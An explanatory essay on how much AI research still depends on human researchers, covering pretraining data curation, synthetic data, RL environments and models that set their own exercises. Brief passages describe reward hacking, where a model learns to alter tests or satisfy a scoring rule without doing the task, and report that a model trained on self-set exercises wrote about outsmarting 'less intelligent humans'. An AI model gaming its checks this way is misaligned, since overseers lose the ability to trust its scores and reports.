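# How far AI progress still depends on human researchers

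## What does it mean to say that AI progress depends on humans?

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people now use for writing, programming or research are large language models: programs with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known ones. For most of the field's history, people did all the work of making each model better than the last. *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, describes AI agents that now do some of this work. They write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

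This delegation is usually called AI research automation. Its end point, if it has one, would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with no human involvement. Some researchers expect this within a few years. Others hold that people still drive every major advance and will continue to. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "depend" means, and the second disagreement is hard to see without some idea of how a laboratory makes a model.

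### From raw data to a working agent

A laboratory first collects web pages, books, computer code and pictures, far more than anyone could look through. It then curates them by removing spam and near-duplicates, deciding what counts as low quality, setting the proportion of code to prose, and choosing whether to add synthetic data, which is text that another AI model has written or rewritten. Somebody also has to choose the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), its size, and how much computing to use to train it. During pretraining, the model predicts what follows each stretch of text in the collection, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the right continuation more likely. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because lists of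 questions on the web continue that way.

Post-training covers everything after that. In its simplest form, the laboratory trains the base model on example conversations, so someone must decide what a good answer is, how long it should be and which requests to refuse. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a rule scores each attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The task, the software where the model attempts it and the scoring rule together make up an RL environment. The reward is verifiable if a program can compute the score, for instance by running code against its tests. The designers choose the tasks and their difficulty, and write a scoring rule that only a properly done job will satisfy. Writing such a rule is hard because a model whose score rises whenever the tests pass may learn to alter the tests,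 which is a case of reward hacking. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* notes that computer-use environments also take a considerable amount of rote software engineering. For example, an imitation web shop needs a working login and basket before a model can practise buying things in it.

Both phases also involve vision. Language models process text in small chunks called tokens, and pictures must be converted into similar chunks, so designers choose how finely to divide them. They also choose which pictures and captions to train on. The finished model is then given scaffolding (or a harness), which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that let it act as an agent over many steps. Someone decides what the agent may access, what it keeps in memory and when it must stop and ask. Then people test it and decide whether to release it.

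Real projects are less tidy than this sequence. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists over sixty tasks in AI research. The group considered sorting them by stage of training but decided against it, because writing code for experiments would have appeared under every stage and some tasks fitted none. It used six categories that follow the research cycle instead, and rated each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). A 3 means that AI does large parts of the task while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together. The ratings are the group's own guesses, but a scale like this is still better than asking whether a task "is automated".

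The work at every stage can also be divided more coarsely, between research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, makes this distinction. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and allocate computing power. Engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs, build environments and collect datasets. In practice the two jobs overlap.

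For a long time, computers did only a narrow part of the work of improving AI. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) describes how training searched for the best weights while the architecture, data, objective, weight-update rule and code stayed mostly fixed. People had chosen all of these beforehand. Models now help shape them too, most visibly by creating training data.

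### The claim in its holders' words

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, set out the claim clearly in a December 2025 letter, *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He wrote that training on the public web gave language models broad knowledge fairly cheaply, but that progress got harder once laboratories had used nearly all of the open web. To make a model handle a particular programming language or discuss a niche of healthcare or finance, researchers may now have to find or generate a lot of relevant data, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To make a model use a web browser, developers may have to build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng calls the process "piecemeal" and says that it takes "a lot of manual decisions". He observes that people generalise much further from much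 less practice. He suggests that they may represent non-text input better, and says that the way language models turn images into tokens still looks to him like a hack.

Ng is not predicting a stall. He expects piecemeal improvement to keep progress rapid, with many years of hard work ahead.

Others draw gloomier conclusions from similar observations. A passage in Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* compares current practice to earlier expert systems, for which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. Now the specialists supply worked examples, and training copies them into the model. On this view, the laboratories' need for such effort suggests that the models lack the core of learning that a general intelligence must have. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets 100 billion will flow into training data* reports a related argument that reinforcement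 learning works well for code because code has clear reward signals and complete training data, while many other fields have neither. Pickering (2026) makes the strongest version of the case in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*. He grants that models generate data, write code and evaluate outputs for their successors, but denies that this is self-improvement, because people still select the objectives and the data is still curated and checked outside the model.

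These arguments don't show that humans have to do the work. Ng says that each new skill requires work by researchers, which was a fair description of 2025. But paraphrasing a medical text or building an imitation website doesn't require a human, so progress could stay as piecemeal as he says while AI agents did the work. Pickering's argument has a similar gap, because whatever is "outside the model" could be a second model that picks the data for the first. The observation that current models need far more examples than people do to learn still holds. It matters a great deal for cost, but it doesn't settle who has to produce the examples.

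### Four things people contribute

People can be necessary to AI progress by supplying inputs, labour, direction or authority.

Inputs are example answers, picture labels, ratings, tasks with known solutions, and the billions of pages that people wrote for other purposes. Labour is the work of writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. Direction means setting goals and judging results. It includes what researchers call taste or research judgement, the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Authority is the power to start or stop a training run or a model's release.

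No sharp line separates labour from direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how its employees' tasks widen with experience. A newcomer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced employee finds out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Reasonable people will disagree about where in this progression the work stops being execution. Judging is also now split between people and models. Laboratories use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, as Toner and colleagues describe. A model may therefore assign every grade under a standard that a person wrote.

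The claim can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. In a laboratory where agents write all the code and run all the experiments, and a handful of people choose the projects, progress depends on people for direction but hardly at all for labour. "AI does nearly everything" and "humans drive every advance" could both be accurate descriptions of it. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to go further, until people mostly read the results of experiments that AIs conducted and reports that AIs reviewed or wrote. People would still have the authority to say no, but they would base their decisions on what the AI systems told them.

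Much of the disagreement over recursive self-improvement is about what the term means. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it for AI "facilitating" its own research and development, which already happens. AISI reserves it for full automation with no human intervention. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that "self-improvement" is used for everything from a model revising its own draft to systems that conduct research alone. It is more useful to specify how much human involvement remains, and where, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) demands of anyone who describes such a process. Humans can also be involved without being the bottleneck. In the mathematical model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop from better AI to better AI research can be nearly closed while people still play a substantial part, provided that the AI's contributions are evaluated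 and put into use efficiently.

### Taking the people away

One way to define how much AI progress depends on humans is to ask whether progress at a given stage would stop, slow or continue if the people there stopped work and AI systems had to carry on as best they could.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, applies a test like this to all AI research. She counts the research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, a threshold she admits is pretty arbitrary. She also defines an earlier point, adequacy, when AI alone can make any progress at all, however slow. At parity, removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people. Supremacy lies beyond both and means that removing the people would speed up progress, just as AI plays chess better without human help.

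In her farming example, removing all farm machinery would probably reduce yields by well over 90%, while removing the farmers would reduce them by 100%, because the machines need people to operate them. The two losses need not add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more productive. So when a laboratory publishes figures showing that AI writes most of its code, they help us estimate how much it would lose without the AI, but are much less useful for estimating how much it would lose without the people.

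Suppose a laboratory wants its model to prepare tax returns for the self-employed. It hires accountants to write out two thousand returns with their reasoning, and then the accountants quit. The laboratory still has the statute, the official guidance and the finished examples. Software can invent taxpayers and compute what each one owes, so the model can keep practising arithmetic. Its practice on judgement calls slows, because no program can supply the right answer to questions such as whether a van also used for school runs is a business expense. Losing human experts might matter less for a different skill. Toner and colleagues point out that AI companies have plenty of data on AI research but may run short of data on other fields, so they could conceivably automate AI research completely and still lack the data to automate other work.

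If the engineers who built the imitation filing portal and restart crashed training runs quit, progress would stop unless AI agents could do that work unaided. Whether they can is an empirical question, and the easiest of the four to test by experiment.

Losing the person who chose the project and reads the results has a less obvious effect. At first the score keeps rising, because the goal is already written down as a scoring rule. But suppose the rule checks only the final sum, and the model has learned to reach the right sum with figures in the wrong boxes. A tax office would reject the return, so the model has stopped getting better at tax returns even though its score is still rising. An AI reviewer might catch this, or might miss the same errors the rule does.

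Finally, AI progress can depend on human authority. If the manager who must approve a release goes on holiday, nothing ships. This dependence comes from rules and is not evidence of what AI can or can't do. The laboratory could hand the approval to software the same afternoon, or keep it with a person indefinitely, even long after software had become the better judge.

The result of the test depends on how long the people stay away, since a laboratory can keep going for some time on the data and plans it already has. Nobody is likely to run the test in full either, because, as Cotra says, no company would bother to hand over its research when AI could only just manage it. The evidence has to come from trials in which agents take over one stage of research, and success at one stage doesn't show that AI could do the rest. If AI takes over coding and experiments but cannot think up new research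 programmes, the pace of progress depends on how quickly people can think them up. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which each round of automation uncovers some new kind of work that only people can do. In that case, AI could pass the test at one stage this year while the people who used to work on that stage had become indispensable somewhere else.

### Routine gains and new methods

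The tax project is routine because it applies known methods to one more subject, as most improvement in AI does. Occasionally, somebody finds a new method. The standard example is the Transformer, a 2017 design that lets a model weigh every part of a passage against every other part and that suits training on enormous amounts of text. For the tax laboratory, a comparably important method would let a model learn the trade as a trainee does, from the rule book and a few dozen corrected returns. That would eliminate most of the data work, in other trades as well as tax.

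Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* argues that each breakthrough made a new source of data useful and was followed by a rush of refinements. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, did this for a large collection of labelled photographs. Transformers did it for the text of the web, RL from human feedback for people's ratings of answers, and reasoning models for automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the common measure of algorithmic progress as the reduction in training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or data. This measure combines breakthroughs and refinements.

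Anthropic argues that the distinction favours automation. Ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which AI does well. Anthropic sells the AI in question, but its description of research seems fair. Its argument leaves open how much the rare ideas are worth. Most refinements since 2017 have been to the Transformer. A laboratory without people might keep improving a method its former staff had left behind for years, and pass every short test of independence, without ever finding the next one. This would be hard to tell from outside, because most laboratories full of people have never found one either.

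## Who decides what a model learns from in pretraining?

Much of the refinement between breakthroughs goes into the training data. The usual source for pretraining is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted 200 billion documents from it, or 240 trillion tokens. Glancing at each document for one second would take more than 6,000 years, so people choose rules for selecting pages instead of picking them individually. Increasingly, they choose programs that search for the rules. The leading laboratories keep their rules secret, so most of the public evidence comes from open projects.

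### From web page to training text

A stored web page contains menus, adverts and code as well as prose, and a program has to extract the prose. Common Crawl supplies text that has already been extracted, but Li and colleagues found that small models scored lower when trained on it than on text from two stricter extraction programs. On a set of 22 language tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the models scored 20.7 with Common Crawl's text and 24.1 and 24.5 with text from the stricter programs. The team chose the program that led to the 24.1 score because it ran eight times faster than the other.

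Duplicates come next. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how the company Hugging Face removed them from FineWeb, its open collection of web text. Their program splits each page into overlapping runs of five words and applies 112 hash functions, each of which turns every run into a number and keeps the smallest. If two pages have a proportion $s$ of their combined runs in common, any one function gives both pages the same smallest number with probability $s$. The program sorts the functions into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates when all eight numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

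$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}.$$

That comes to about 5% for pages that share half their runs, 77% for pages that share three-quarters, and almost 100% at nine-tenths.

The team had assumed that removing duplicates across the whole archive would help, but it barely did. The program worked backwards from the newest snapshot of the web, and by the time it reached 2013 it was discarding about 90% of the pages. So the team trained one model on the 2013 pages the program had kept and another on pages it had discarded, and the model trained on discarded pages did better. The kept pages were mostly ones that never reappeared in a later snapshot, and many were adverts and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked much better.

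The team then derived 16 crude quality rules by comparing more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse collection, tested them by training small models, and kept three. One drops any page where no more than 12% of the lines end in punctuation. The finished FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, and the team trained over 70 models to settle the details. People came up with the ideas to try, and short training runs showed which ones helped.

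### One filter in detail

A rule about punctuation can't separate good explanations from well-punctuated adverts, so the same team built a filter for educational value and named the resulting dataset FineWeb-Edu.

First, people wrote a rubric. It awards one point if a page has basic information relevant to education, a second if it deals even loosely with educational matters, a third if it is fit for use in teaching, and so on up to five for a page perfectly suited to primary or grade school. The team designed the rubric to reward pages suited to schoolchildren so that the grading model wouldn't favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. Then Llama 3, a language model from Meta, scored 460,000 random pages against the rubric.

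Scoring all of FineWeb this way would have cost far too much, so the team used 410,000 of the scores to train a small classifier to predict Llama's scores. On the other 50,000 scored pages, the classifier's F1 score, which penalises both wrong picks and missed pages, was 82%. This measures agreement with Llama, whose scores were treated as correct. The team then ran the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 hours of computing time on high-end AI chips, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, about 1.3 trillion tokens.

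To test whether the filtering helped, the team trained two models of the same size on 350 billion tokens each. The model trained on the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The other model scored 33% on MMLU and 46% on ARC.

The team wrote the rubric and chose the cut-off of 3 after comparing test scores at several thresholds. Llama did the grading. As a side effect of the rubric, FineWeb-Edu contains relatively more about history, culture and politics than FineWeb does, and less about business, finance and law, which would be a disadvantage for a laboratory that wants its model to prepare tax returns.

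The rubric, a few sentences from 2024, still helps determine what new models learn from. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses it, adding only information about the page's language. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies it to 500,000 German pages, alongside two new prompts for coherence and information value. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a new model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu itself.

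The filter has faults that a person would notice. According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the classifier's scores in all 26 subject areas. Human raters who applied the rubric scored pages 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did. These were the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may well be smaller on ordinary pages.

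### Can people recognise useful data?

Li and colleagues ran a test that bears on whether people should do more of the marking. They asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to rate 499 pages as good or bad training material, with three ratings for each page. The raters agreed with one another 71% of the time. The team then checked whether filters whose choices matched the raters' more often also led to better models.

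Filters that agreed more with people about which pages were good did not produce better models. Agreement here is roughly the chance that a filter ranks a page people liked above a page they disliked. A filter that uses a language model to judge whether each page is useful scored about 82% on agreement, but the model trained on its picks scored only 28.5 on the language tasks. Among the simple word-based classifiers, the best and the worst both scored about 73% on agreement, and the better ones produced models that scored above 31 on the tasks.

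This is a small test, with 499 pages and one model size. The raters also judged each page by itself, although a page's value depends on what else is in the collection. A clear noodle recipe is good training text, but the millionth one adds very little. Li and colleagues suspect that human curators would produce collections with too little variety. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that people are needed here for their skill at recognizing good text.

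Human judgement did influence the best filter in another way. The filter learned what good text looks like from some examples of instructions and answers, and from highly rated posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The forum's readers had voted for reasons unrelated to training AI. With these posts and examples, the filter led to a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 when it learned from Wikipedia instead.

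Experts' intuitions about mixing sources haven't been much more reliable. In *DataComp-LM*, adding Wikipedia, books and research papers to web text helped the weaker collections but lowered the score of the best one from 31.1 to 29.9. *OLMoE* (2024), a paper on an open model, found no consistent gain from adding Reddit posts and a set of instruction data to the model's mix. The paper reports no strong intuition about why, and suggests that more automatic mixing might be desirable.

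### A full recipe from 2025

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released all the data and code. The data mixing is largely automatic. Classifiers sort the web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands. The team then trains many tiny models, about five per category, each on a different random mixture. For each test task, it uses the results to fit a formula that predicts the score from the mixture's proportions. A search program then finds the mixture with the best predicted average score that repeats no source more than about four to seven times.

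The resulting mixture is weighted heavily towards science, mathematics and software. In a check on larger models, it improved the average score, but 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. The team also repeats the best pages more often. In one example, it drops the bottom 40% of a topic's pages and includes the top 5% seven times.

People still made choices that the search couldn't make. When the team gave the procedure a set of tests weighted towards mathematics or code, it produced mixtures that favoured mathematics or code, so whoever picks the tests indirectly picks the training data. People also decided how to handle personal data in a crawl of academic PDFs. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give someone's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. Human annotators worked out which types of document are meant for the public, and two small models then applied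 that distinction to the whole collection, removing 4.9% of the documents. No training run could have shown which documents to remove, because training on bank statements doesn't make a model worse at mathematics.

### Text written by models

After the main run, Olmo 3 goes through midtraining, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens aimed at particular skills. About 58% of those tokens are synthetic, based on adding up the entries in the published list of sources. Some of the synthetic data is rewritten from existing text, such as question-and-answer sets made from Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles. To test a candidate dataset with little compute, the team continues a model's training on five billion tokens of it plus five billion of web text, then compares the result with that of training on ten billion tokens of web text alone.

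Rewriting training text can save a lot of compute. Pratyush Maini and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding paraphrases of messy web pages, some of them written as questions and answers, made pretraining about three times faster. A related technique, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities while using 3% of its training compute. The larger model has to be trained first, so distillation does more to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities than to create new ones.

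Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that if each model learns from text written by the previous one, quality declines over the generations until the output is close to nonsense. They called this model collapse. Each generation learns from only a sample of what the last one could produce, so rare things drop out and don't come back. A bell curve narrows in the same way. If each generation fits a curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous curve, using the standard maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each time, leaving about 37% after 100 generations.

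The usual reply to concerns about model collapse is that laboratories keep their human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that collapse comes from replacing the old data. If each generation instead adds synthetic data to the real data, the error stays below a fixed limit however many generations there are. They proved this for linear regression and found the same pattern in experiments with small language models. Laboratories can easily keep the human text they have, but new human text gets harder to find as models write more of the web.

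### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data account for a large part of AI progress, which makes it matter more who curates them. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but it performs vastly better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to training data that are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test. Llama 2 probably still does better on text far from those tasks, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Forecasters, by contrast, tend to credit "algorithms" with every gain that extra computing doesn't explain.

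He was writing from experience and admitted he had no detailed evidence, but he proposed training old and new model recipes on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of this experiment, with one recipe and one open dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget, 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, the 2025 data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

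The gap is large, but there are reasons to be careful with it. The scores come from ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and curators often tune their collections on tests of that kind, as the FineWeb team did. The Pile, a collection that includes patents and legal opinions, scored worse than the plain web pages of 2019, probably because the benchmarks don't cover patents. The two gains must also overlap quite a bit, because multiplying the two factors gives 44, while the newest recipe and the newest data together yielded a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about fifteenfold over six years.

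The main rival explanation is scale. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises a paper by the research group MIT FutureTech, which finds that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from innovations that help more as computing grows. In one of the paper's measurements, cited by Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A small experiment would miss most of such a gain. But the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and it measures how well models predict text, which may not reflect the benefit of data chosen to teach particular skills. The two results are therefore compatible. Data seem to account for much of the progress at small scale, but nobody has measured their share in the largest models, which may be less sensitive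 to some junk in the data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* also cites a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could have found by training on different collections and comparing the results.

### Agents that choose the data

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google select 14 million documents, 2.6% of the total, from ClimbMix, a web collection by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The researchers supplied facts about each document, such as its length, topic, repetitiveness and how well a small model could predict its text. An agent wrote a selection program, and the system trained a 125-million-parameter model four times on a sample of the selected documents. The agent then received the score and tried again. The agents wrote 1,200 programs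 in all.

One of the two winning programs cleverly rewards predictable text only if its wording is also varied, because repetitive boilerplate is easy to predict too. On models with 1.3 billion parameters, ten times the size used in the search, both programs beat three methods designed by people, but so did picking documents at random. Random selection was slightly better than the agents' programs on one measure and slightly worse on the other.

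The agents beat human methods that did worse than a random sample of ClimbMix. Those methods may have had little left to improve, because NVIDIA's pipeline had already cleaned the dataset. One of the measures also favored the random sample, because it was based on predicting a held-out slice of ClimbMix, which a random sample naturally resembles.

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative comparison, although it mostly concerns fine-tuning, a stage after pretraining, of models that handle pictures and text. Agents had ten attempts to choose 10,000 training examples out of 665,000. Models trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 31.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 33.3 and 33.2 for two published selection methods and 33.7 for Anthropic's coding agent. In a small pretraining test, the same agent also beat the best published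 filter. The agents caused fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 attempts.

The agents weren't very inventive. In one session that the researchers described in full, only two of the ten attempts tried a new kind of method, and most of the others adjusted the proportions of the data sources. Giving agents a list of strategies or access to research papers didn't fix this, but requiring every attempt to cite, implement and adapt a published method helped. Under that rule, an agent combined two ideas from human researchers' papers into a policy that beat the published methods with a tenth of their data.

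### If the data team left

Programs already do nearly all the extracting, sorting and grading of pretraining data. If a laboratory's whole data team quit, agents could take over and keep tuning the filters for some time. The laboratory would still depend on human work for its inputs, namely the web pages, the forum votes and the papers behind the agents' ideas, but it already has most of that work stored.

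Losing the team's direction would hurt more. In both experiments with agents, people chose the pool of data and the score to maximise. As with the tax model, such a score could keep rising after the model stopped getting more useful. Neither experiment let agents choose new tests, so the results don't show whether they could.

The team also had the authority to decide what data the laboratory could use, including whether to respect a website's request not to be crawled and whether to train on bank statements. An agent could make those decisions too, but no benchmark score would show whether it had made them well.

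## Who supplies the tasks and the scores in reinforcement learning?

AI laboratories could pretrain on text that people had already written for the web. No comparable stock of tasks existed for reinforcement learning, so somebody has to construct most of them from scratch, as SemiAnalysis notes. Each task also needs a way to score the attempts. People can rate answers, but that is slow, so laboratories use verifiable rewards, which a program computes, wherever they can.

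### How a model learns from a score

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and the training software compares each score $r_i$ with the scores of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's advantage. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

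Suppose the tax model fills in the same return eight times and gets it right twice. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two successes an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. Training then shifts the model towards what it did in the two correct attempts. Somebody had to supply the return and a rule for checking the answer, but didn't have to show the model how to fill it in.

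If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, the software sets every advantage to zero, and the model learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

If a model makes eight attempts at a task, the chance that all of them fail is under 1% for a task it solves half the time, 10% for one it solves a quarter of the time, and 85% for one it solves 2% of the time. Making 64 attempts cuts the last figure to 27% but takes eight times as much computation.

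The tasks have to be hard for the model but not too hard, so the set of suitable tasks changes as the model improves. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for an Epoch AI newsletter, and several wanted tasks the model solves at least 2–3% of the time. Laboratories use up tasks by training on them, because they might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

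### Building the tasks

Building programming tasks is already largely automatic. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stores millions of fixes along with the tests that confirmed them. According to SemiAnalysis, the SWE-rebench project started from 450,000 proposed code changes. A language model worked out how to install each piece of software, and a program kept a change only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix and all the failing tests passed after it. This left about 21,000 tasks. Another project, SWE-smith, makes extra tasks by planting bugs in working code. People wrote the original code and tests, but mostly years ago and for other reasons. SemiAnalysis believes that companies are now buying defunct startups partly to turn the startups' private code into tasks.

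Office work has no such archive, so engineers build imitations of Airbnb, Slack or Excel in which a model might look for the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates. Accountants, doctors, lawyers and other specialists then design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the scoring. A program may run a strict check, or a person or a language model may apply a rubric.

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, but said an especially complex software engineering task could cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of something like Slack costs perhaps $300,000. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, so a bad task can waste more than its price. Many tasks are bad, and one laboratory researcher complained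 that "everyone" has an AI throw together a buggy website that is useless for training.

The trade in RL environments grew quickly in 2026. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 environment companies in January. In February, Scale AI, an older data supplier, wrote that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026). Bespoke Labs raised $40 million, partly from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Plato raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

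Total spending is hard to estimate because most contracts are private. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is much less than OpenAI's projected 2026 budget for research computing, which was about $19 billion.

Halluminate, the company in Shao's headline, gives some idea of how much human labour a sale involves. It builds environments for financial work, has nine employees, and reports yearly revenue in the mid-eight figures, or roughly $5 million per employee. It also relies on people outside its staff. For a test it published in August, practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed 88 tasks about company acquisitions, and the best of seven leading models averaged 51%. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that the environments must double in complexity every six to eight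 months to remain useful for training, or grow about three- to fourfold a year.

### Are specialists the bottleneck?

In *Sweatshop data is over*, an essay for Mechanize, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that the need for specialists' knowledge now holds AI progress back. Early chatbots could learn from simple labels supplied by workers paid a few dollars an hour. Current models have mastered the basics but fail at long, complicated jobs. An environment that trains a model as an infrastructure engineer must reward it for building systems that pass a few tests and also keep running when a part breaks, resist attacks and cope with growth. Much of the knowledge needed to build such systems is tacit, meaning that experienced engineers use it without ever having written it down. The essay concludes that specialists will have to work on environments full time for months.

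It also notes that AlphaGo Zero, a Google program, used more computing in training than OpenAI's GPT-3 but could play only Go, because it had practised nothing else.

Mechanize makes money if laboratories believe this, so its argument should be treated with caution, though it may still be right. Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed with part of the argument. One founder said that writing good tasks takes domain knowledge and skill at prompting more than expertise in machine learning. Another said that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the difficult part is managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried about contractors secretly using language models to write the tasks. If a laboratory can't tell when this happens, its checks may be poor, or the models may write tasks well enough that it doesn't need the contractors.

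The essay makes a good case that the standard for a job has to come from someone who knows the job. But that person may not need to write every exercise, and several teams have tried using models to write them.

### Models that set their own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent its own programming exercises. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program in Python to get the output. Each exercise hides one of these three, so the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. The reward for proposing an exercise is one minus the model's own success rate at solving it, or zero if it always or never succeeds, so the model earns most from exercises that are hard but possible. The only example the team supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

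A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected scored 48.6. The average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. On tests resembling the training exercises, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

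People chose the checker, the three types of exercise, the reward rule and the starting model, which had already learned from a great deal of human code. When the team trained the model only to solve exercises, not to propose them, its average score fell by just 1.4 points. The model was apparently already quite good at setting useful exercises, at least in programming. Zhao and colleagues still want human oversight of such systems, partly because a Llama model trained this way wrote about outsmarting "less intelligent humans".

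In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which does without Python as well, one copy of a model writes mathematics questions, another answers each one ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The first copy gets the highest reward when about half the answers match the most common one. People chose the subject, the voting rule, a penalty for repetitive questions and the starting model.

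A 4-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. Smaller models began to decline sooner. The questions had become harder, so the most common answer was wrong more often. As judged by GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, the accuracy of these answers fell from 79% after the first round to 63% after the third. By then the training was rewarding the model for many of its mistakes. The problem was worse in *AERO* (2026), where majority answers were only 35% accurate by the fifth and final round. A different self-checking method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate, but its accuracy also fell as the questions got harder.

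Python doesn't have this problem, because it runs hard programs as accurately as easy ones. R-Zero lacked a source of correct answers outside the model, but such a source doesn't have to be a person.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used this idea to train a full-scale model. An agent received a category, such as trip planning, and gathered data from the web. It then wrote tools, a task, a solution and a program to check solutions. After that, it made the task harder and repeated the process. One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A plan like this is tedious to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

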